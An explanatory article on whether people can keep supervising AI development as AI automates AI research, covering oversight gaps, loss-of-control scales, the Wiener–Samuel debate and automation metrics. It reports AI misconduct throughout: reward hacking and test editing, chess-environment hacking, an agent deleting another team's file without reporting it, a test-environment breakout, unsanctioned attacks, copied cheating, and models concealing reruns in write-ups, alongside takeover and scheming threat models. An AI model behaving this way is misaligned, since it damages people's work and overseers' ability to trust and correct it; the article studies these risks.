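# Can people keep supervising AI development as machine learning speeds up?

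## What supervising AI development means

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the work of building and improving AI systems: collecting data, writing code, running experiments, testing the result and deciding whether to release it. Until recently, people did nearly all of this. At the companies with the most capable systems, AI now does a growing part of it, and staff spend more time directing and checking work they used to do by hand. Supervising AI development means understanding that work and using that understanding to direct, correct or stop it. Researchers disagree about whether people can keep doing this as the work speeds up, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they use words like "pace" and "control" to mean different things.

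### Models, agents and the stages of research

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but in machine learning they write a procedure that finds rules from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, in which a model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training uses billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. Researchers still poorly understand what goes on inside the finished network.

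Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns broad patterns from text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

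A score only stands in for what the developers want. Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers meant to reward, as when a coding model edits a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. Misalignment is the broader term for any mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Here, "pursues" describes observable behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.

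A model by itself turns an input into an output. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a code editor or a browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. It produces a plan, runs a command, receives the result and runs the next command. Many models also write intermediate text while they work on a problem. This text, called visible reasoning or chain of thought, improves results on hard problems, and supervisors can read it.

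*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Suppose a team suspects that a model learns better when its training data come in a certain order. The first stage is having that idea and ranking it above others. The second is designing the experiment, which includes writing the code and preparing the data. The third is running the experiment, which for a large training run means watching many machines for signs of failure. The fourth is analysing the results. If the new method makes it into a finished model, a decision about release follows. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems for any of this work, from a single script to the whole sequence.

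Some stages of AI development are easier to hand over to AI than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models internally, reports that by mid-2026 Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its ability to choose which goals to pursue. Some stages are also easier to check than others. A badly chosen research question is harder to notice than a bug, which often crashes the program, because the code can still be clean and the results tidy.

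### Oversight, and the gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as people understanding the process and exercising informed control over it so that it yields the outputs they want. Both understanding and control are necessary. A manager who can cancel any experiment but cannot tell a sound one from a flawed one does not oversee the research in this sense, and neither does a junior researcher who can spot flaws but has no authority to act on them.

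Three further terms come from the same paper. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the expertise, time and tools available for it, whether or not anyone uses them. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets:

gap = demand − oversight achieved

Oversight can't exceed the capacity for it, so the gap between the oversight demanded and the oversight achieved is at least demand minus capacity. It can easily be larger, because companies may skip checks they have the capacity to make.

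More capacity to check AI work is not enough if the amount of work grows faster, as a hypothetical example shows. A company's AI agents submit 100 code changes a week, and each takes an hour to check carefully. Staff have 80 hours a week for this, so 20 changes go without a careful check. A year later, a new review tool lets staff check twice as many changes per hour, but the agents now submit 400 a week. Staff can carefully check at most 160 of them, which leaves 240.

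But if the agents have become so reliable that only one change in four needs a person's attention, demand falls back to 100 hours and the gap closes. To judge whether supervision is adequate, we need to know something about how often the agents go wrong and how much damage a mistake would do, as well as the number of reviewers and the amount of code.

Chan and colleagues find reasons the gap could widen or narrow. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. Automation may also free researchers to spend more time checking. But a company may cut staff, or researchers may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that lets them notice errors. Losing a skill because a machine now does the work is called deskilling. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.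 It lowers the quality of a review without changing how long the review takes, so measures based on hours spent, like the one in the example, would miss it.

Demand is the hardest of these quantities to measure. More oversight costs money and slows research, and people differ in how much money or speed they would give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand rather than its absolute level, and they propose 14 metrics because so little data exists. Two proposals for closing the gap are scalable oversight and augmented intelligence. Scalable oversight covers methods, usually AI-assisted, that are meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. In augmented intelligence, a machine supports human judgement and a person stays responsible for the result.

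### Three kinds of pace

"AI is speeding up" can refer to how fast a machine acts, how much it produces, or how fast each generation of AI improves on the last. These can differ widely, as they do in Anthropic's own figures.

Anthropic reports one example of faster action. Training jobs started crashing by the tens of thousands after a software upgrade. An engineer asked Claude to investigate and had a confirmed fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. The volume of work has also grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Improvement between model generations is usually measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a person would need. That length has been doubling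 about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

None of these numbers measures the speed of research as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Eight times as much code can yield less than twice as much research because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If writing code took half of a project's time, writing it instantly would only double the project's pace.

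Fast action, high volume and rapid improvement create different problems for supervisors. When an AI agent acts fast, they have little time to step in before it does damage, so they have to set limits in advance on what it may do. A high volume of work wears out reviewers even when each item is harmless and nobody is in a hurry. Rapid improvement from one model to the next is mostly a problem for slower institutions, since an evaluator or a legislature may have only just understood one model when the next arrives.

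### Who does the supervising

Researchers, managers, outside evaluators and governments supervise AI development separately, with different powers and different information. A researcher can read an agent's output and stop a job at once, but sees only a small part of the work. Managers decide on budgets, computing power and release, relying largely on what others report. Outside evaluators test the models that a company lets them test. Governments can compel companies to act, but they see the least. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports the findings of an expert workshop held in July 2025, noted that evidence about automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Companies also often use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may be studying an older model than the one the developer is using.

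*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which a failure at any step can break. It also argues that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. A company may fully control its models while the government has no say over them. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave a handful of executives running a research programme that once needed thousands of people. Those executives may have excellent oversight of the programme while society has very little.

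### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control, in the broad sense, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It may be local and temporary, or general and permanent. Official definitions cover different parts of that range. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". One of the playbook's examples is a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably meets the European definition, but it does not meet the safety report's, because regaining control was simple.

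Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control instead of one threshold, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation, such as a single runaway task, causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and containing it may require great sacrifices. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

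The grades are helpful, but the measurements behind them are limited. The team found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a short disaster from a lasting one with the same cost. They also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer have much influence over their future. That loss would also be permanent, so a description of the top grade needs to include it.

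*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) grades loss of control by its warning signs rather than by the damage done. At level 0 there are no signs. The next levels cover behaviour that appears only in research settings, and then isolated incidents in real use. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work. A system could rise on this scale while doing almost no damage, so the scale can give warning before serious harm occurs.

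People can also lose control of AI without any system working against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. It judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause active loss of control, partly because agents failed on long tasks. The point about long tasks soon became dated. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, the research group METR had found that one Claude model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

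### The claim, step by step

People who worry about supervision often say that AI will build AI faster than people can follow, and that people will lose control. This statement combines seven claims.

1. Training gives AI systems abilities and habits that their designers did not put in and cannot fully predict. If designers could predict them, checks made in advance might be enough.
2. AI systems take over most of AI research. This fails if choosing problems and judging results remain human work.
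3. Automation makes AI progress itself faster. Shortages of computing power, or experiments that simply take time, could prevent that.
4. The need for oversight grows faster than the oversight people provide. More reliable agents could reverse this, as in the example of the code changes.
5. Better tools do not close the gap. They might, if people can see enough of what models do, or if AI systems can check one another dependably.
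6. Serious faults pass through the gap and into later systems. Many unchecked errors will be harmless, and later tests may catch others.
7. Nobody with the power to stop the process does so in time. Rules, or an agreement among developers to slow down, could make this step fail.

If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about one time in five. This calculation is only an illustration, and it understates the risk to supervision because it treats every step as necessary. Faster progress, for example, is not. In the example above, the gap widened because agents produced more code, and it would have widened even if each new model were barely better than the last. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, but a plateau would not by itself preserve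 supervision.

Researchers disagree about what kind of fault the sixth step requires. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) assumes a highly capable, misaligned system that passes its misalignment on to its successors. It also assumes the system is inclined to scheme, which means taking covert actions towards goals its developers do not share. Stix and colleagues allow that an ordinary malfunction could also start a loss of control, if the system already had enough access and resources when it went wrong. Solving alignment would not rule that out.

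## How learning machines come to exceed what their designers put in

The first claim in that chain is that training gives AI systems abilities and habits their designers did not put in. This contradicts an old belief that machines have no originality and can produce only what somebody first put into them. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He attacked the belief in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960.

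### Wiener's thesis

Wiener wrote that people who believed a machine contains only what people put there took comfort in the conclusion that they could interfere with it or change its policy whenever they liked. They therefore dismissed the novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might take control of mankind.

Wiener argued that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them both effective and dangerous. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps too late for that understanding to be useful.

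The thesis makes claims about both skill and danger, and they need different evidence. For the claim about skill, Wiener had a good example in a computer program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice.

### How the checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote his checkers program in his spare time and described it in July 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. To choose a move, the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, usually at least three moves deep. It could rarely search to the end of the game, so it gave each position where the search stopped a score estimating how good it was. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest.

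The estimate was a weighted sum of features:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Each feature was a number comparing the two sides, such as how many squares each could move to, and its weight determined how much it counted. Samuel himself fixed the part of the score that measured who had more pieces. He also listed 38 other features that he thought might matter, but he did not know how much each mattered, or even whether some were good or bad, so the program had to work that out.

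As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the program uses two features, mobility and control of the centre, each with a starting weight of 2. It can move to position A or B, and the two sides have equal pieces in each.

| Position | Mobility | Centre control | Score with weights 2 and 2 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 4 | 5 |

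With equal weights, A scores 6 and B scores 4, so the program moves to A. After the opponent replies, the program looks ahead again and its estimate falls to −4, so the estimate of 6 was far too high. Mobility had raised that estimate and centre control had lowered it, so the program should have given mobility less weight and centre control more. If the weights change to 1 for mobility and 4 for centre control, the program moves to B the next time it has the same choice.

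Samuel's program made this correction gradually, using a running record of how well each feature had predicted whether the estimate would rise or fall. It used 16 of the 38 features at a time and regularly replaced the least useful one with another from the list. For practice, it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program usually made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, in case it had got stuck with weights that no small adjustment could improve.

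Samuel could not have written down in advance the weights his program would learn. In the first series of 28 games, all the weights started equal, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that what had counted in a player's favour now counted against that player. After 42 games of a second, more stable series, the largest weight was 262,144, on a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre, and the twelfth largest was 16.

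### How good it became

Wiener wrote that such programs were markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel's own summary gives 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, but the difference matters little. Samuel usually limited the machine to about 30 seconds a move, and games in the first series averaged 68 moves, so 28 games would have taken up to about 16 hours.

Samuel asserts in his summary that a computer can learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program, but the results in the body of the paper are more modest and do not include a match against Samuel. The program played extremely poorly in its first seven games. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were describing it as a better-than-average player. It still had not learned to win with two kings against one king in a corner.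 Wiener noticed the same clumsiness in the end game.

The program's lead over its author may not have lasted, either. Wiener recalled in a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the machine could systematically beat its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers". Samuel conceded in a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that even a much improved version could not outplay masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program still left many people with the false impression that computers had solved checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

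All this is thin evidence that machines outclass people in general, but Wiener's thesis did not depend on that. He was arguing against the view that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and one program that became better than its author at one game, even for a while, is enough to refute that view.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel disagreed that his program proved this, and in September 1960 *Science* published his reply, which he called a refutation. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. Any aims it seems to have are either ones the programmer specified or lesser ones it derives from those by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel could even imagine programs that rewrite their own rules and machines that design better machines, but only after somebody had instructed them how.

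Samuel's view did not soften with age. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that these fears had proved largely unjustified. In a draft, he accused people who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Much of Samuel's case holds up. He alone set the checkers program's purpose, as his 1959 paper makes explicit. He programmed it to score having more pieces than the opponent as good. Reversing the sign of that term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and practice would only make it better at giving its pieces away. Samuel wrote that the experimenter has to set the sign because it is one of the instructions that define the task. He could also manually return the program to an earlier state if the learning went wrong.

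But the give-away example also weakens Samuel's argument. If he had reversed the sign by accident, the program would have followed his instructions perfectly while doing the opposite of what he intended, and it would have become steadily better at it. Programs often do what their programmers wrote but not what they intended, and this happened in Samuel's own experiments. For part of the second series, a programming error disabled the routine that let Beta take over Alpha's weights. Early versions oscillated in a way he compared to an unstable electrical circuit. Bad play by an opponent often led the program to learn the wrong lesson.

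The two men meant different things by "put in" when they considered whether the machine produced anything that had not been put in. Samuel put in a procedure, and the weights followed from that procedure and the games played, so in this sense he put in everything. But he did not know the weights and could not have found them without running the program. If "put in" covers every consequence of an instruction, known or unknown, then the old belief that a machine produces only what was put in is true but not reassuring, because a designer can no longer use it to predict what the machine will do.

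### From skill to loss of control

Wiener went further than his evidence allowed. He reported that the checkers programs could beat their programmer, and concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the person who made them. But a program can beat its programmer without escaping his control. Samuel could lose every game to his program and still switch it off, reset it, or reverse a sign to make it play to lose.

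Greater skill leads to lost control only if what the machine gets better at differs from what its designers want, and they don't notice or can't correct the difference before it does harm. In that case, more skill makes matters worse, because the machine pursues the wrong thing more effectively. Otherwise, a machine can be far better than its designers at a task and remain a very useful tool.

Wiener supplied the first half of this premise later in the same article. He warned that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt needs to be certain that the "purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. His example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the game's rules for winning do not match what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

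In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener says that a system learns if the way it turns inputs into outputs changes to improve its performance by some criterion of merit. Somebody has to choose that criterion, and the system improves by it even if the choice was bad.

Samuel ran into a small version of this problem and mentioned it in a footnote. His program learned by making its estimate of the current position agree with what it found by looking ahead. It could have reached perfect agreement by estimating something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, but those estimates would have been useless for playing checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to count pieces. He could do so because he had one program and one criterion, and he spotted the loophole.

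### Training on the score

Today's developers have far more criteria to get right. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses only the score, not what the developers intended it to measure. If a shortcut scores as well as honest work, nothing in the algorithm favours the honest work.

Some rough arithmetic, again with invented numbers, shows when reward hacking pays. An agent has to fix a bug, and it scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.6. Editing the tests so that they always pass scores 1 every time, so training favours editing the tests. Now the developers add a checker that catches half of these edits and scores them 0. The average for cheating falls to 0.5, and honest work pays better. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, cheating pays again. In general,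 it pays whenever

1 − (chance of being caught) > (chance of honest success).

Developers can discourage cheating by catching more of it, or by making models good enough that they don't need to cheat. But if the checker finds only clumsy cheating, training will favour subtle cheating. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually relies on human inspection or on another language model acting as judge, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent has used one.

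The safety group Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them to beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly but hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36% of runs. Samuel's program could not have done this because it could only choose from a list of legal moves, whereas these models had access to a computer. We can infer little from these rates about how models behave on tasks they can do, since an unwinnable game creates an extreme incentive to cheat.

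Models also cheat outside chess. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. These evaluations test what a model can do, so cheating makes their results harder to trust, because a model may seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

### Christiano's warning

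Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, based a warning on this premise in November 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

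Cheating on tests is a long way from that, and the argument depends on at least two further steps. The habit has to carry over from training tasks to situations with much higher stakes. Models also have to become capable enough to get around the people responsible for the grading, as well as the grading itself.

Some evidence supports the first step. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to score well on a cybersecurity test. The second step, and therefore the three-year date, depends on how fast capabilities grow and how good supervision is by then, neither of which can be determined from cheating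 rates.

### How much models cheat, and whether developers can reduce it

Leading models differ in how often they cheat, so this kind of training can't be the whole explanation. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with more of the ranking from Faisal.

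| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

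The exact order near the top means little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches the score of GPT-6.2 Sol at one end and Gemini 4 Neon at the other. But a margin of that size could not explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

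Encouragingly, cheating rates have fallen sharply between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated in less than 20% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. So training on scores does not inevitably produce a high rate of cheating, and some developers have found ways to reduce it. This is evidence against any version of Christiano's argument in which gaming the grading simply gets worse as models improve.

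The figures don't show why the rates fell. The better models may have learned to respect what users want. They may also have become good enough at the tasks that they no longer gain by cheating, in which case cheating could return on harder tasks. Or they may cheat in ways the tests don't detect. NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that cheating could become a bigger threat to evaluations if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

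Good behaviour on one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. In September 2026 AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of the model at the top of Gray Swan's table, in simulated cybersecurity evaluations with some of its safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

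Even a very low rate of cheating can produce many cases. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and 0.8% of them involved cheating, it would have 800 cases a day to find. Most might be trivial, but the company couldn't know that without finding them.

Agents also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped somewhat, but most agents still copied it. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh task with no teammates' work to copy, compared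 with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

A developer that runs agents in teams therefore can't rely on cheating rates measured one agent at a time. Besides catching and rejecting a cheat, the developer has to keep it out of the agents' shared record so that the others can't read it.

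## How much of AI development AI systems already do

Agents that cheat, or copy one another's cheating, are a bigger problem for supervisors if agents do most of the work. The second claim in the chain is that AI systems take over most of AI research. Companies' and outside researchers' figures on how far this has gone look hard to reconcile, mainly because they describe different stages of research. AI systems write nearly all the code at some companies, but without human help they finish fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person a few hours. It is much less clear how well they choose what to investigate.

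### Code

Code is the easiest output to count. Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% in September, according to an Anthropic securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Earlier in the year, Chan and colleagues cited a figure of 50% for new code at Google. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too.

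Anthropic reported that output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2024 level, and in the filing it gave a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the earlier one describes the typical engineer, while the later one may be an average raised by a few people running many agents at once.

Neither the share nor the volume of code measures how much human work Claude has replaced. Suppose people wrote all of Anthropic's code in 2024 and its engineers still wrote just as much by hand. If total output were 45 times as large, they would write about 2% of it and Claude about 98%, even though Claude had replaced none of their work. Clark's account does suggest that people have stopped writing most code by hand, but the percentages alone can't show this.

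Lines of code also overstate progress because code now takes so little effort to produce. Engineers can ask for scripts, charts and tests that they would never have bothered to write themselves, and these are probably worth less on average than the code they did write. An agent may use 200 lines where a careful programmer would use 50, and if it later fixes its own mistake, the fix counts as output too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use agents, warns that the amount of code is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

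### Whole tasks

It would be more useful to know what share of the research AI systems carry out themselves, but someone has to judge that. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this estimate on its own models' ratings of the work.

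Models can rate far more work than people could read, but this method leaves a lot of room for error. A rater has to decide whether Claude led a project or only helped, and if many projects are close to that line, a small improvement in Claude can move a lot of them across it. A model may also overrate the work of other models, or believe a write-up because it sounds confident. The result also depends on whether tasks are weighted by length. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude would have led 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. The rise since February is probably more informative than the level, provided that the raters applied the same standard in both months.

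In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. This measures only running time, so an agent that makes no progress all day adds as much to it as one that solves the problem.

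OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research. In January, code was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, and technical help and experiment monitoring had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. Fewer researchers were attending the sessions where other teams help them troubleshoot experiments, and one team had stopped holding the sessions.

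In November OpenAI estimated how often agents finished a task without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, and quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

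These success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, so they don't measure the share of all OpenAI's research that agents do. Success is also difficult to judge. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge it and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include those that people find hardest to check. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

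In July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol did this autonomously from a fairly underspecified prompt. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the models and their risks, does not mention Sol's role in training Luna. In the card, OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR also concluded that Sol did not enable fully automated AI research, according to R&D World, although METR did not consider its own numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

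METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more controlled way to measure how much a model helps. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so that the best researchers couldn't all pick the better model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it didn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

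### Choosing what to try next

Day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make these decisions better than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But people probably make their worst choices at difficult points, so Claude might compare less well on ordinary decisions. The test also didn't cover choosing what to investigate, because somebody had already chosen the question for each session.

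The ability to choose research questions is harder to test because there is no answer key. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the one experienced researchers preferred. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, it estimates that human researchers agree with the labels only 77% of the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, judged models by the results of their experiments instead of by experts' preferences. They wrote eight new research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and gave each one a clear numerical score. The model being tested decided what experiments to run and interpreted the results, but could not write the code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote it, so a model couldn't make up for poor ideas by programming well. Each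 run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to act as the Researcher with the same Coder and the same budget. At least two attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure was the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time ÷ model's chip time, for the same score

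The multiplier is 2 if the model took 20 hours to reach the score the expert had after 40. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3, at an average cost of $282 a run compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems and a model's multiplier could easily be ten times higher on one than on another.

The leading models' multiplier doubled about every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they ignored chip time and looked only at the quality of the final result. That measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have recently improved much more in how fast they reach a good result than in how good their final result is.

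### Finding something new

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a more open-ended task (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the paper describing that method or could use the internet. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

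Both models exaggerated their results. When they were making little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

Epoch AI then tried two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. These models apparently still have trouble implementing a good idea, even when they don't have to come up with it.

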